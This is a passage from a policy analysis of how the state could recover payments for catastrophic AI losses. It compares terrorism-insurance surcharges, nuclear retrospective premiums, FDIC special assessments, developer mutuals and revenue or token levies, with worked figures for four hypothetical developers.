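| $20 billion | $8.8 billion | $11.2 billion | $15.7 billion | $15.7 billion |
| $50 billion | $22 billion | $28 billion | $29.0 billion | $39.2 billion |
| $75 billion | $33 billion | $42 billion | $13.6 billion | $36.0 billion |
| $100 billion | $44 billion | $56 billion | Nothing | $20.6 billion |

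In both years the required recovery rises with the loss until the loss reaches the retention amount, and then falls. So policyholders repay everything after a moderate disaster, but taxpayers may bear much of the cost of an enormous one. The point at which recovery becomes optional has moved, however. On the 2026 figures, insurers would have to bear $58.7 billion of a $100 billion loss to reach it. Their deductibles would need to total about $48 billion, so insurers with roughly three quarters of the market would all have to exhaust theirs. An attack on a single city might not affect that many insurers.

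The retention amount rose because premiums rose. Congress left the formula unchanged in the last reauthorization, in 2019. Premiums for 2023 to 2025 imply a retention amount of about $62.5 billion for 2027.

Congress left little explanation of the 40 percent addition, which multiplies the amount to be recouped by 1.4. *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2017), by Congress's audit agency, GAO, relays the Congressional Budget Office's view that the addition makes up for tax revenue lost when businesses deduct the surcharge from their taxable income, and gives the government some compensation for bearing the risk. The addition also improves the law's budget estimate. According to Webel, an earlier factor of 1.33 made the programme budget-neutral on paper, and 1.4 makes it reduce the deficit.

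### Deadlines and discretionary recoupment

The Treasury must finish mandatory recoupment by the end of September 2029. According to GAO, such deadlines originated in a Senate rule that new laws should not add to the deficit over set periods of about six and eleven years. Because of the deadline, the size of the surcharge depends heavily on the date of the attack. If the Treasury began collecting $39.2 billion in January 2027, it would have two years and nine months and would need about 4.4 percent of premiums each year. If the same attack happened a year later, the Treasury would have one year less and would need about 6.9 percent. The original law capped surcharges at 3 percent of premiums, but Congress removed the cap for mandatory recoupment in 2007.

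The 3 percent limit still applies to discretionary recoupment, through which the Secretary may recover federal payments that the mandatory formula leaves out. In the $100 billion case on 2026 figures, those payments total $41.3 billion. The Secretary must consider the cost to taxpayers, the state of the economy and whether smaller businesses could still afford insurance, but faces no deadline. At 3 percent of 2025 premiums, the surcharge would raise $9.8 billion a year and recover the full amount in a little over four years.

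GAO simulated a harder case, in which the Treasury had $62.5 billion to recover through surcharges. Recovery took ten years under one method and 28 under another. The longer estimate assumes that a 3 percent price rise would lead some customers to buy less insurance, so premium income would grow by about 1 percent. It counts only that net gain toward the debt.

Every policy in the eligible lines carries the surcharge, including policies whose holders declined terrorism cover and policies from insurers that received no federal money. Charging all these policies keeps the rate low, but businesses without terrorism cover help pay for the losses of businesses that had it. The Secretary may adjust the surcharge for rural areas, smaller commercial centres and differences in exposure between lines.

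The programme expires on December 31, 2027. The House voted 373 to 15 to extend it (Recamara, *Senate committee clears TRIA extension as brokers flag market uncertainty*, 2026), and the Senate passed its own version by unanimous consent on September 28 (Hemenway, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, 2026). Both versions would extend the programme by seven years, but they differ on key thresholds, so at the end of September the two chambers still had to agree on a text (Rosanes, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*, 2026). A late extension would still do damage. Insurers told the Federal Insurance Office that they would begin excluding terrorism from policies that start after January 1, 2027, because those policies could still be in force when the programme ends.

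### Is it a subsidy?

From 2003 to 2025, insurers earned about $64.1 billion in premiums for terrorism cover, between 1 and 2 percent of their total premiums in the eligible lines. They paid the Treasury nothing for backing that cover, an arrangement critics describe as free reinsurance.

Defenders can reply that the $64.1 billion insurers have earned from terrorism cover in 23 years paid for the insurers' share of losses, not the federal share. Insurers told GAO that they price only their own share. In the $100 billion case they would bear $44 billion, more than two thirds of those premiums. However, they do not keep the premiums in a separate fund. Accounting rules forbid insurers to create loss reserves for events that haven't happened, so income left over in quiet years joins their general capital, which also has to pay for hurricanes and fires.

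The other part of the reply is that the Treasury gets its money back. GAO concluded that the size of the subsidy depends on how much people expect the Treasury to recoup. The subsidy is zero if they expect full recoupment, but could be as high as $1.6 billion a year if they expect none, with most of the benefit going to policyholders. To get this figure, GAO multiplied the most the Treasury might owe, about $65 billion, by the 2.5 percent a year that private reinsurers typically charged other countries' terrorism programmes. The estimate is rough because nobody has ever sold that much terrorism reinsurance. Australia's programme, one of those GAO based the rate on, bought just under $2 billion.

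On the 2026 figures and Webel's assumption about deductibles, the law requires full recovery for any attack that costs up to about $70 billion, so on paper only larger attacks are subsidized. It is less clear whether the government would collect the money. The Treasury would be raising the cost of insurance for most American businesses just after a disaster that had probably weakened the economy. One insurer that GAO interviewed doubted that the government would do this, and GAO warned that large price increases could weaken the political will to collect. Congress could also change the law.

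A free backstop may also be hard to end. After the riots of the late 1960s, the federal government sold riot reinsurance for a premium. Private reinsurers returned, and the programme closed in 1985. TRIA began as a three-year measure, and either of the pending bills would carry it into its fourth decade. A private reinsurer will struggle to compete with a government that charges nothing in advance, though terrorism may simply be harder to insure than riots.

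### The alternatives GAO examined

In 2015 Congress asked GAO to study other ways of funding the programme. GAO looked at a premium that would pay for the federal share of losses and could replace recoupment. It also looked at a smaller fee for the government's promise to pay, with recoupment still in place. Pool Re's payments to the British Treasury are a fee of the second kind. GAO also considered requiring or allowing insurers to set money aside.

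GAO estimated the effects on prices with two methods, both assuming that a 10 percent increase in price reduces purchases by about 6.3 percent. In the first, insurers add a fixed percentage to their prices and accept losing some sales. In the second, they raise prices until the extra income, after lost sales, covers what they owe, which produces much larger increases. The table shows the results of both methods for a federal premium of about $1.6 billion a year.

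| Policies that carry the cost | Rise in price | Fall in purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism cover only | 16 to 43% | 10 to 27% |
| All eligible commercial lines | 0.8 to 2.1% | 0.5 to 1.3% |
| All property and casualty insurance | 0.3 to 0.8% | 0.2 to 0.5% |

The amount of money is the same in each row. If only the buyers of terrorism cover paid, up to a quarter of them might drop it, leaving more of the losses from an attack uninsured. Hardly anyone would change their behaviour if everyone paid, but many payers would get nothing for their money.

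GAO simulated recoupment after a $40 billion attack in 2019, which required the Treasury to collect $30.8 billion in four years and nine months. Prices in the eligible lines rose by 3 to 8 percent and purchases fell by 2 to 5 percent. An identical attack in 2017 would have required the Treasury to collect less, $26.4 billion, but prices rose by 6 to 17 percent because it would have had only 21 months to collect the money.

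These increases are larger than the 0.8 to 2.1 percent from a premium on the same policies, but policyholders would pay a premium every year and a surcharge only after an attack. GAO cautioned that actual effects could fall outside its ranges because, for example, insurers might absorb part of either charge to keep customers, or an attack might change the demand for insurance.

The set-asides could take several forms, and GAO did not estimate their effect on prices. Under two House proposals, insurers would have kept part of their terrorism premiums in separate accounts, which could also have paid the federal share. Insurers and state regulators objected that money reserved for terrorism could not pay hurricane claims, so the rule might make an insurer more likely to fail after an ordinary catastrophe. Looser versions would let insurers use the money for any claim, or only add terrorism to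 the calculation of how much capital they need. Most insurers already hold several times the required capital, so these versions might change little.

A premium based on risk would also have to be priced, and several insurers and trade associations told GAO that no reliable model of terrorism existed. AI has the same problem. Recoupment avoids it because the Treasury already knows the size of the loss when it sets the surcharge. Recoupment also costs less to run, though the saving is small next to a charge of $1.6 billion. Treasury officials estimated that they would need three people to manage contractors after an attack, and another 15 to 20 full-time staff if they had to collect a premium every year.

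### The same surcharge for AI losses

In the example industry, a disaster costs the public layer $40 billion. With TRIA's factor of 1.4, the Treasury would have to collect $56 billion. Over ten years that is $5.6 billion a year, or about 2.6 percent of commercial premiums in 2019 ($214.3 billion) and 1.7 percent in 2025 ($327.0 billion). If Congress gave the Treasury only 21 months, as can happen under TRIA, the surcharge would be nearly 10 percent of 2025 premiums.

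The ten-year rate looks affordable, since a hospital that pays $2 million a year for insurance in the eligible lines would owe about $34,000 more. Like most other payers, though, the hospital would be paying for the failure of somebody else's model. Workers' compensation accounts for about a quarter of premiums in the eligible lines, so employers would pay roughly $13 billion of the $56 billion through that line alone. Their shares would depend largely on how many workers they have and how dangerous their workplaces are.

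The developers would pay almost none of the surcharge. If all four together spent $500 million a year (an invented figure) on policies in the eligible lines, their surcharge would be about $8.6 million a year, or 0.15 percent of what the Treasury collects. A developer that covered its own losses and bought no insurance would pay no surcharge. To make the AI industry pay, the Treasury would have to bill developers directly.

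Congress could limit the surcharge to policies that cover AI, which would at least reach businesses that use it. But that market is still small. If premiums totaled $5 billion a year, also an invented figure, a surcharge of $5.6 billion would more than double the price of every policy. GAO's estimates for terrorism suggest that many customers would then drop their cover, leaving fewer policies to repay the debt. A surcharge after a loss needs a large base of policies that customers cannot easily drop, and for AI the only insurance base of that size consists mainly of businesses that build no AI.

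TRIA's rules for sharing losses would need changes too. An AI accident could not be certified as an act of terrorism, because the law requires an intention to coerce. A new law would need its own definition of an AI disaster and an official to apply it. If terrorists used an AI system in an attack, the existing programme might already pay, since it covers cyber policies in the eligible lines.

The deductible is a less obvious problem. It suits an attack that destroys part of one city and leaves a few insurers with enormous claims, but a faulty AI model could harm customers of every insurer at once. If a $55 billion insured loss were spread across the industry in proportion to premiums, it would fall entirely within the $65 billion of combined deductibles, and the Treasury would pay nothing. When the Federal Insurance Office modelled large cyberattacks, it similarly found that insurers with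 enough cyber exposure to suffer very large losses also tend to have large deductibles, which makes federal payments less likely.

Congress could calculate the deductible from AI premiums alone. If those premiums totaled $5 billion, insurers' deductibles would total $1 billion. Insurers would also pay a fifth of the remaining $54 billion, and the Treasury would pay the other $43.2 billion. With the same 20 percent deductible, the Treasury would therefore pay either nothing or nearly four fifths of the loss, depending on which premiums Congress counts.

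TRIA only reimburses insurers for claims they have paid, so where policies exclude AI, victims of a loss would get no federal money. TRIA addressed the same problem in 2002 by requiring insurers to offer terrorism cover. An AI version would need a similar requirement, which insurers would probably resist unless the deductible were low enough for them to survive a bad year.

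## Assessments on AI developers after a loss

With an assessment, the state pays for the loss and then bills AI developers directly, so the money comes from the firms whose models create the risk. Most of the money from a surcharge on insurance policies would come from businesses that build no AI. Because there are few developers, billing them is simple, but the state has to rely on a handful of companies to stay solvent after a disaster in their own industry.

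### The nuclear industry's retrospective premium

US reactor owners have faced this kind of assessment since 1975. Under the Price-Anderson Act, private insurance covers the first $500 million of damage at each site. If an accident at any site exceeds that, all the owners must pay a retrospective premium. They share the excess equally per reactor, up to a maximum that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adjusts for inflation. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the maximum at about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the scheme, the owners could owe about $15 billion in all. If a court finds that the damage may exceed even this, they owe up to 5 percent more, which is $7.9 million per reactor, or about $750 million in all.

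The premium gradually replaced public money. The government had promised up to $500 million on top of $60 million of private insurance. In 1975 Congress set the premium at $5 million per reactor and reduced the government's promise by a dollar for every dollar of additional private cover. As Arceneaux and colleagues recount, the promise reached zero in November 1982, when the 80th large reactor received its licence. Eighty premiums of $5 million and $160 million of insurance then added up to $560 million, the same total as before. An AI law could likewise start with a large public layer and shrink it as developers become able to pay more.

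The nuclear scheme shows how to bill an industry, but its premium pays for a layer beneath the state's and doesn't reimburse the state. Congress would have to approve compensation for damage above the limit, and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes that the law does not specify where that money would come from.

No accident has yet triggered the premium. The largest accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million, well within the first layer.

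### Friedman's shared residual liability

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a frontier developer causes a catastrophe it cannot pay for, all the other developers should have to pay the rest. Friedman models this on state guaranty funds, through which insurers cover claims against an insolvent member, and hopes that sharing the bill would also lead developers to monitor one another.

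The simplest trigger is insolvency. Other developers pay nothing until the responsible firm can pay no more, so no firm can pass on a loss that it could have covered. But the failing firm might be the one best placed to limit further harm, or be close to a breakthrough in safety. Its staff and technology might also go to a less scrupulous competitor, perhaps a foreign one. Friedman therefore considers triggers that would keep the firm in business: a fixed sum of damages, a percentage of its capacity to pay, or a decision by a designated authority. Insolvency could also remain the trigger except in special cases.

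An earlier trigger moves part of the bill to competitors. If developer C could raise $20 billion by selling everything it owns, a trigger at half that amount would spare C $10 billion and charge its competitors $10 billion more. Friedman suggests treating such payments as loans that the responsible firm must repay over time. This could work for a modest shortfall, but if C owed $40 billion at 4 percent interest, the interest alone would be $1.6 billion a year, nearly 18 percent of its revenue.

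Each firm's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from its compute, parameter count and AI revenue using the formula described earlier. After a loss, the total is known, so the formula only has to divide it among firms. But the proposal does not specify how to weight the three inputs, and developers, especially small ones, would have reason to dispute the weights.

In Friedman's scheme, developers pay victims directly, without a public layer, so compensation is limited to what the industry can afford. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, far more than AI developers could pay between them. Friedman acknowledges that the scheme also depends on courts finding the first firm liable. A state that had already paid for a loss could avoid relying on a court finding by making its own payout the trigger, and then use the formula to recover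 the money.

### How the FDIC collected after the 2023 bank failures

The FDIC has collected money in this way. When Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, the government protected all their depositors, including those with more than the insured limit. The deposit insurance fund bore the cost, and the law required the FDIC to recover it through a special assessment. The FDIC's *Special Assessment Pursuant to Systemic Risk Determination* (2023) set out to collect $16.3 billion over eight quarters.

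The FDIC charged the banks it judged to have benefited most from the rescue, mainly large and regional banks with many uninsured deposits (FDIC 2023). Each quarter, a bank paid 3.36 basis points on its uninsured deposits above $5 billion, measured at the end of 2022. A bank with $7.5 billion of uninsured deposits therefore paid 0.0336 percent of $2.5 billion, or $840,000 a quarter. Banking groups with less than $5 billion in total assets paid nothing. The FDIC counted 115 groups subject to the assessment.

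The estimated loss kept changing as the FDIC sold the failed banks' assets. It rose to $19.2 billion in March 2024, and the FDIC planned two extra quarters of collection. By September 2025 it had fallen to $16.7 billion. In *Interim Final Rule on Special Assessment Collection*, Felton (2025) recommended dropping the extra quarters and cutting the last quarter's rate to 2.97 basis points. The FDIC is still disputing a $1.71 billion claim on deposits at Silicon Valley Bank. It will reduce the banks' ordinary assessments if it has collected too much, or send one final bill if it has collected too little.

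The first payments were due in June 2024, fifteen months after the failures, and the last in March 2026. An AI assessment would need the same provisional bills and later corrections, probably for much longer. The last lawsuit over Three Mile Island, for example, ended in 2003, 24 years after the accident. The FDIC's fixed base is also worth copying. The FDIC measured deposits at a date before the failures, so banks could not reduce their bills by moving deposits afterwards. Without a fixed base, an AI developer could cut its share by training less or moving revenue to another company. However, a fixed base would also exempt firms founded after the loss.

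An AI fund would find it harder to collect from developers than the FDIC did from banks. The banking groups paid an average of about $145 million each over two years, and they had just benefited from a rescue that calmed their own depositors. The surviving AI developers might win some of the failed firm's customers, but compensating its victims would do little to protect the survivors' business.

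### Dividing the bill among A, B and D

In the example industry, C causes the $40 billion loss and fails. The Treasury wants to collect $56 billion over ten years, or $5.6 billion a year, the same amount it would collect through a surcharge on insurance policies. Repaying a $40 billion loan at 4 percent interest over ten years would take about $4.9 billion a year, so the $5.6 billion would more than cover principal and interest.

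The table shows what each survivor would owe per year on three different bases, with the percentage of its revenue in brackets.

| Developer | By revenue | By training compute | By yearly chance of causing a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3.69 billion (6.2%) | $3.29 billion (5.5%) | $1.60 billion (2.7%) |
| B | $1.85 billion (6.2%) | $1.98 billion (6.6%) | $3.20 billion (10.7%) |
| D | $0.06 billion (6.2%) | $0.33 billion (33%) | $0.80 billion (80%) |

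Although D is the safest developer, it would owe a third of its revenue if the state divided the recoupment bill by compute, and four fifths if the state divided it by risk. A risk-based premium charged before a loss would cost D $20 million a year. D could manage that, but its risk-based share of the recoupment bill would probably bankrupt it, because the bill is 28 times the industry's total premium and has one fewer payer. Giving revenue and compute equal weight would reduce D's bill to about $200 million, a fifth of its revenue.

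The bill would be heavier if a larger developer had failed.

| Developer that causes the loss and fails | Chance that it is this one, if a loss occurs | Survivors' combined revenue | Yearly bill as a share of that revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | $40 billion | 14.0% |
| B | 40% | $70 billion | 8.0% |
| C | 30% | $91 billion | 6.2% |
| D | 10% | $99 billion | 5.7% |

The nuclear industry hardly has this problem, because the loss of one reactor leaves 94 others in the scheme. In the example, A's failure would remove 60 percent of the revenue the state was counting on. A might be large enough to survive and pay something itself, but a law that relies on this should specify how much A would owe.

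### When every payer is in trouble at once

Even these percentages assume that the survivors keep their revenue. After a $40 billion AI disaster, customers might abandon AI products, regulators might suspend models similar to C's, and investors might stop funding the industry. If the revenue of A, B and D fell by 40 percent, the yearly bill would rise from 6.2 to 10.3 percent of their revenue. If the bill were divided by compute, D would owe 55 percent of its revenue. A developer that was already spending more than it earned would have to raise the money from investors when they might be unwilling to provide it.

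If D then went bankrupt, the state would have to add D's share to the bills of A and B or go without it. Friedman describes the developers as jointly liable, which suggests that A and B would pay. That protects the Treasury at first, but each default makes the next one more likely. If B failed too, A alone would owe $5.6 billion a year, or 15.6 percent of its reduced revenue. The private insurers in the American nuclear pool, by contrast, chose not to be liable for one another's defaults. Under that rule, taxpayers would bear whatever D and B failed to pay.

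A developer's credit rating is therefore a poor guide to how much the state would recover. The rating reflects the developer's general ability to pay its debts, but the state needs the money only after an AI disaster. An assessment could look safe for years because developers were thriving, yet fail the first time the state used it.

Utilities should be more dependable payers than AI developers, since people still need electricity after a nuclear accident and many reactor owners sell it at regulated prices. But among the eight owners whose finances Arceneaux and colleagues examined, FirstEnergy's generating subsidiary had filed for bankruptcy in March 2018 and Pacific Gas and Electric in January 2019.

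### Caps, collateral and Treasury advances

The nuclear scheme limits what an owner must pay each year to $24.7 million per reactor, so collecting the full $158 million would take more than six years. Arceneaux and colleagues estimated how larger yearly bills would affect Exelon, which owned the equivalent of about 17 reactors. At $20 million per reactor, close to the cap at the time, its earnings per share would fall by 12 percent. At $150 million per reactor, it would make a loss. The cap keeps the owners solvent, but the Congressional Research Service notes that it could delay payments to victims.

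With a public AI layer, victims would already have their money, and a cap would delay only the Treasury's recovery. With a cap of 5 percent of revenue, A, B and D would pay $4.55 billion a year, and the Treasury would recover its $40 billion and 4 percent interest in about eleven years. If their revenue fell by 40 percent and stayed there, recovery would take more than 22 years. If it fell by more than about 65 percent, the payments would not cover the interest, and the debt would grow. A cap helps if the developers are short of cash for a few years, but the Treasury could not recover its money from an industry that has collapsed.

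The state could also ask for security in advance. Under the NRC's *§ 140.21 Licensee guarantees of payment of deferred premiums*, each reactor owner must show every year that it could pay. It may use a surety bond, a letter of credit, a loan arrangement or government securities in escrow, or submit a certified financial statement showing that it would have enough cash within three months. The financial statement costs little, but for an AI developer it would prove almost nothing, because it would describe the firm's cash before the disaster.

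Real collateral is expensive. Nobody knows beforehand which developer will fail, so each would have to secure the largest bill it might face. With shares based on compute, A would have to secure $4.00 billion in case B fails. In case A fails, B would have to secure $3.36 billion, C $1.68 billion and D $0.56 billion. The $9.6 billion total would guarantee only one of the ten yearly payments. If banks charged 1 percent a year for letters of credit, the developers would pay $96 million annually, almost half the layer's expected cost of $200 million, and none of it would go to the state. D would also need a bank willing to risk $560 million on a company with $1 billion in revenue.

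The form of the collateral matters as much as the amount. Government securities would keep their value after an AI disaster, while developers' shares and data centres might not. A letter of credit is only useful while the bank keeps renewing it, and a bank might stop after a disaster. Several insurers left the American nuclear pool after September 11, and one left after the 2011 Fukushima accident, although the pool had insured nothing there. An AI law could let the state draw the full amount as soon as a bank refused to renew.

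Under nuclear law, the government also pays a reactor owner's premium if the owner fails to, and the owner must then reimburse the government, as set out in the NRC's *§ 140.22 Commission guarantee and reimbursement agreements*. The private insurance pool would also advance up to $30 million after a single accident and recover it with interest. These advances get the money to victims, but the lender still loses if the owner never recovers financially. A public AI layer is already an advance of the whole $40 billion, so the most important issue is how the state's claim ranks against other creditors' claims when a developer goes bankrupt. Congress could put the state first, but banks would then expect to recover less from a failed developer and would probably charge every developer more for loans, even if no disaster ever happened.

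### A mutual owned by the developers

Developers could prepare for an assessment by insuring one another. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani et al., 2026) argues for a mutual insurer that would enforce standards, review members' incidents and pool safety research, with the developers' own money at stake. Friedman expects shared liability would encourage firms to form one, and points out that many of the largest US law firms belong to mutuals even though they compete. The mutual might offer basic cover to developers that meet minimum safety standards and further layers of cover to those that exceed them.

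*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* recommends another precedent from the nuclear industry as a model. Reactor owners must carry at least $1.06 billion of property insurance per site to clean up their own sites, and the only provider is now Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the owners formed themselves. In 2019 it also reinsured 27 percent of the private pool's liability cover.

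A mutual would mainly help the public layer by giving the surviving developers time to recover or raise money. If the four developers together paid it $1 billion a year, it would have $10 billion before interest after ten years without claims, enough to cover less than two years of the $5.6 billion annual bill. The mutual would have to invest outside the AI industry so that its reserves didn't lose value when its members did.

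The mutual could not use the same reserves to pay both the assessments and the industry's own layer of losses. In the earlier example of a $55 billion disaster, a pool of all the developers pays $14.5 billion before the state pays anything. If the mutual were that pool, the disaster would have emptied it before the first assessment arrived. To pay assessments, it would need either a separate reserve that the developers fund in advance or reinsurance from investors whose money does not depend on AI.

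## Levies on revenue and on units sold

An assessment after a disaster can raise only what the surviving developers can still pay. A revenue levy avoids that problem by taking a percentage of every developer's sales each year, while customers are still buying. A unit levy takes a fixed sum for each unit sold, such as a barrel of oil, a dose of vaccine or a token (the fragment of text developers use to measure and bill for use of their models). Unlike a tax on profit, both levies apply even when the seller makes no money.

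A revenue levy of 0.2 percent would raise $2 million from a developer with sales of $1 billion and costs of $3 billion, while a profit tax would raise nothing. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. A public layer that relied on a profit tax would therefore collect nothing from them at present.

A weakness of unit levies is that their share of the price changes when prices do. The investor Mark Cuban has proposed a federal charge of less than 50 cents per million tokens, according to Digital Today. At 50 cents, the charge would be 5 percent of the price if a developer sells a million tokens for $10, but 50 percent if competition cuts the price to $1.

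Tokens are also hard to define. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, head of the think tank American Action Forum, asks in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) how anyone would identify a single one. A developer that packed twice as much text into each token would halve its bill under Cuban's charge. It would save nothing under a levy set as a percentage of the tokens' value, because each token would sell for twice as much.

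### What counts as AI revenue

Subscriptions and fees for access to a model clearly belong in the levy's base, but developers may record them differently. If a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud platform that keeps $20, the developer might record revenue of $100 or $80, depending on its contract. The levy needs one rule for both cases, or developers with identical sales will owe different amounts.

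A revenue levy can also count the same AI twice. Suppose a developer sells $100 of access to a software firm, which builds the model into a product and sells it for $300. A 0.2 percent levy raises 80 cents if both firms owe it and 20 cents if only the developer does. Writing for Brookings, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood recommend taxing tokens only at the retail level and exempting sales between businesses, so that the tax doesn't accumulate along the supply chain. That suits a general consumption tax, but a loss levy designed this way would exempt much of the use that could cause large losses. It therefore seems better to charge the developer once, on its first sale outside its own corporate group.

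Revenue from advertising beside a chatbot's answers should count too, since a developer could otherwise avoid the levy by making its chatbot free and selling advertisements. It is harder to work out how much a search engine earns from an AI summary above ordinary links. Office software with a built-in AI assistant has a single price that covers both the assistant and the software's other features. When a developer uses a model in its own business, there is no sale on which to charge the levy.

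The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) addresses a similar gap. It would tax the gross receipts of data centres, but a company that runs its own AI service in its own data centre has no receipts from the computing. The proposal would therefore add up part of the cost of the buildings and equipment, yearly expenses such as electricity and wages, and a profit markup. The operator would owe tax on the greater of this total and its actual receipts. The rule would cover very large operators, for example those with more than $25 billion of data-centre assets, and data centres that mainly serve a very large customer.

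A loss levy could count three things as AI revenue. The first two are what outsiders pay a developer and its affiliates to use its models, and income from advertising beside the models' output. The third is an estimated price wherever the developer bundles a model with something else or uses it internally, and most disputes would be about these estimates.

### A bundled model and a free one

Suppose a cloud company sells its own model only as part of an office suite. The suite has 100 million users, who each pay $30 a month, up from $24 before the company added the model. The company's invoices list the AI at $1 per user, and running it costs $2.

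| How the state measures AI revenue | AI revenue per year | Levy at 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Price on the invoice | $1.2 billion | $2.4 million |
| Running cost plus 25 percent | $3.0 billion | $6.0 million |
| Increase in the price of the suite | $7.2 billion | $14.4 million |
| Price of the whole suite | $36.0 billion | $72.0 million |

The first measure is almost useless because the company decides what the invoice says. The price increase is a reasonable guide in the first year, but after five years nobody may know what the suite would cost without AI. A levy on the whole suite would also cover software that isn't AI, such as spreadsheets. Cost plus a markup is probably the most dependable of the four, although a company that runs its model cheaply would pay less.

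A bill that Representative Greg Casar introduced in August 2026 would use market prices instead. According to PRIA's summary, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a developer would owe either 2 percent of the fair market value of the tokens it processes or 3 percent of its AI sales and certain deals with related companies, whichever is larger. In an interview relayed by TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, Casar says this would stop firms from gaming the tax by redefining a token.

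However, the unequal rates leave a loophole. The token calculation applies only when recorded sales fall below two thirds of the tokens' value. A company whose bundled tokens are worth $3 billion owes $90 million if it records their full value as sales, but only $60 million if it records $2 billion. Equal rates would remove this advantage. The bill's treatment of internal use is also unclear. PRIA describes a tax on tokens processed, while the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) describes one on tokens sold, which would not cover a model that a company uses only for its own work.

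A developer that releases open weights lets anyone download its model and run it. If developer D in the example industry gave its model away and had no other sales, its levy would fall from $2 million to zero. Its expected loss would still be $20 million a year, and could be higher because D could not withdraw the model if it proved dangerous.

The state could charge companies that host the model for paying customers. Casar's bill would charge the company that deploys an open-weight model, but only if it uses the model to reduce its workforce costs. That condition suits a tax meant to pay for lost jobs, but in a loss levy it would exempt a laboratory that used the model to design chemicals without dismissing anyone. Cuban would exempt all open-source models and any models that people run on their own devices. A tax on data-centre receipts would at least raise money whenever someone rented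 computers to run D's model, whoever had trained it.

### The levy in the example industry

A levy of 0.2 percent of revenue covers the four developers' expected loss of $200 million a year.

| Developer | Revenue levy | Risk-based premium | Difference | Levy per dollar of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $120 million | $40 million | +$80 million | $3.00 |
| B | $60 million | $80 million | −$20 million | $0.75 |
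| C | $18 million | $60 million | −$42 million | $0.30 |
| D | $2 million | $20 million | −$18 million | $0.10 |
| Total | $200 million | $200 million | 0 | $1.00 |

A pays three times the loss it is expected to cause, and the extra $80 million covers what the other three underpay. C underpays by the most in dollars. The rate is too low to be a serious burden on any of the four. If A passed the whole charge on to its customers, a $100 bill would rise by 20 cents.

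### Where proposed AI taxes would send the money

None of the main proposals from 2025 and 2026 to tax AI revenue or tokens earmarks the money for losses. Casar's bill would put all its receipts into a fund for creating jobs, and its rates would rise with unemployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from model use, which the government would redistribute in some way (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Cuban expects a token charge to raise $10 billion a year and would use it to reduce the federal debt, according to TodayOnChain. The Oxford professor Ben Ansell wants an international token tax to help fill expected gaps in government revenue, according to The National (2026). The Senate staff asked for comments on how to spend the data-centre tax, and Senator Ron Wyden's priority is people harmed by economic changes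 from AI.

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would require companies with more than $200 million in gross receipts from AI businesses to give half their equity, rather than cash, to a public fund. The fund could not spend anything for the benefit of an insolvent AI company. A court might apply that ban to compensation for the company's victims as well as to rescues, because each claim the fund paid could reduce the company's debts.

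*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists systemic risks from rapid frontier development among the harms that taxes might address, alongside lost jobs and pressure on the environment.

A loss levy could be a small part of any of these taxes. A 3 percent tax on the example industry's revenue would raise $3 billion a year, and Congress would need to reserve only a fifteenth of that, $200 million, to cover the public layer's expected loss. Cuban's $10 billion figure implies at least 20 quadrillion tokens a year at 50 cents per million. At that volume, a tax of one cent per million would also raise $200 million.

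The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* points out that slowing AI adoption conflicts with raising revenue, because a tax that sharply reduces the use of AI also shrinks its own base. A 0.2 percent levy largely avoids this conflict, but the jobs taxes might not. If their rates rose during mass unemployment and customers used less AI, a loss fund with the same base would also receive less.

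### The oil spill fund

The United States already has a loss fund that relied mainly on a unit levy. The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays for federal responses to spills and compensates people for certain damage. The government then tries to recover the money from those responsible. The tax began in 1990 at 5 cents a barrel and reached 9 cents in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025). It raised about $500 million a year, according to QOSHE's *Trump and Congress Just Gifted Big Oil a Multimillion Dollar Stocking Stuffer* (2025), an op-ed that favours the tax. The fund grew from $485 million in 2006 to $9.6 billion in 2024. It earned $362 million in interest that year, more than it had been spending in recent years.

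Congress has repeatedly let the tax lapse. It ended in 1994 and returned in 2006. It lapsed again for two months in early 2018, according to Argus Media's *US Congress allows oil spill tax to expire*, and for all of 2019. The IRS says it expired again on December 31, 2025. A large balance makes renewal look unnecessary, and an AI fund that went decades without a claim would face the same argument, even though $9.6 billion would cover less than a quarter of the $40 billion loss in the example.

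Congress has capped the fund's spending on any one spill at $1.5 billion so that a single disaster could not empty it. The Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010 cost BP and the other responsible companies about $67 billion, nearly 45 times that limit. The fund stayed within its limit because those companies paid the costs directly. A public AI layer would have to pay when the responsible developer cannot, so a similar limit would defeat its purpose.

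Cargo ships and some oil are also covered without being taxed. In 2011 the IRS concluded that the tax does not apply to crude from oil sands, though the fund can pay to clean it up. An AI levy could easily repeat this mistake if separate laws defined the revenue that developers pay on and the losses that the state covers.

### The vaccine injury fund

The US vaccine injury programme avoids that mismatch by covering only vaccines that Congress has taxed, according to HRSA (2025), the federal agency that runs it. The rule stops manufacturers from free-riding, but it can leave people injured by untaxed vaccines without access to the fund. A 2026 bill summarized by PRIA would allow the government to add vaccines against Covid-19, RSV, dengue and shingles to the taxable list. If AI cover also depended on a levy, people harmed by a free model whose developer owed none would get no compensation.

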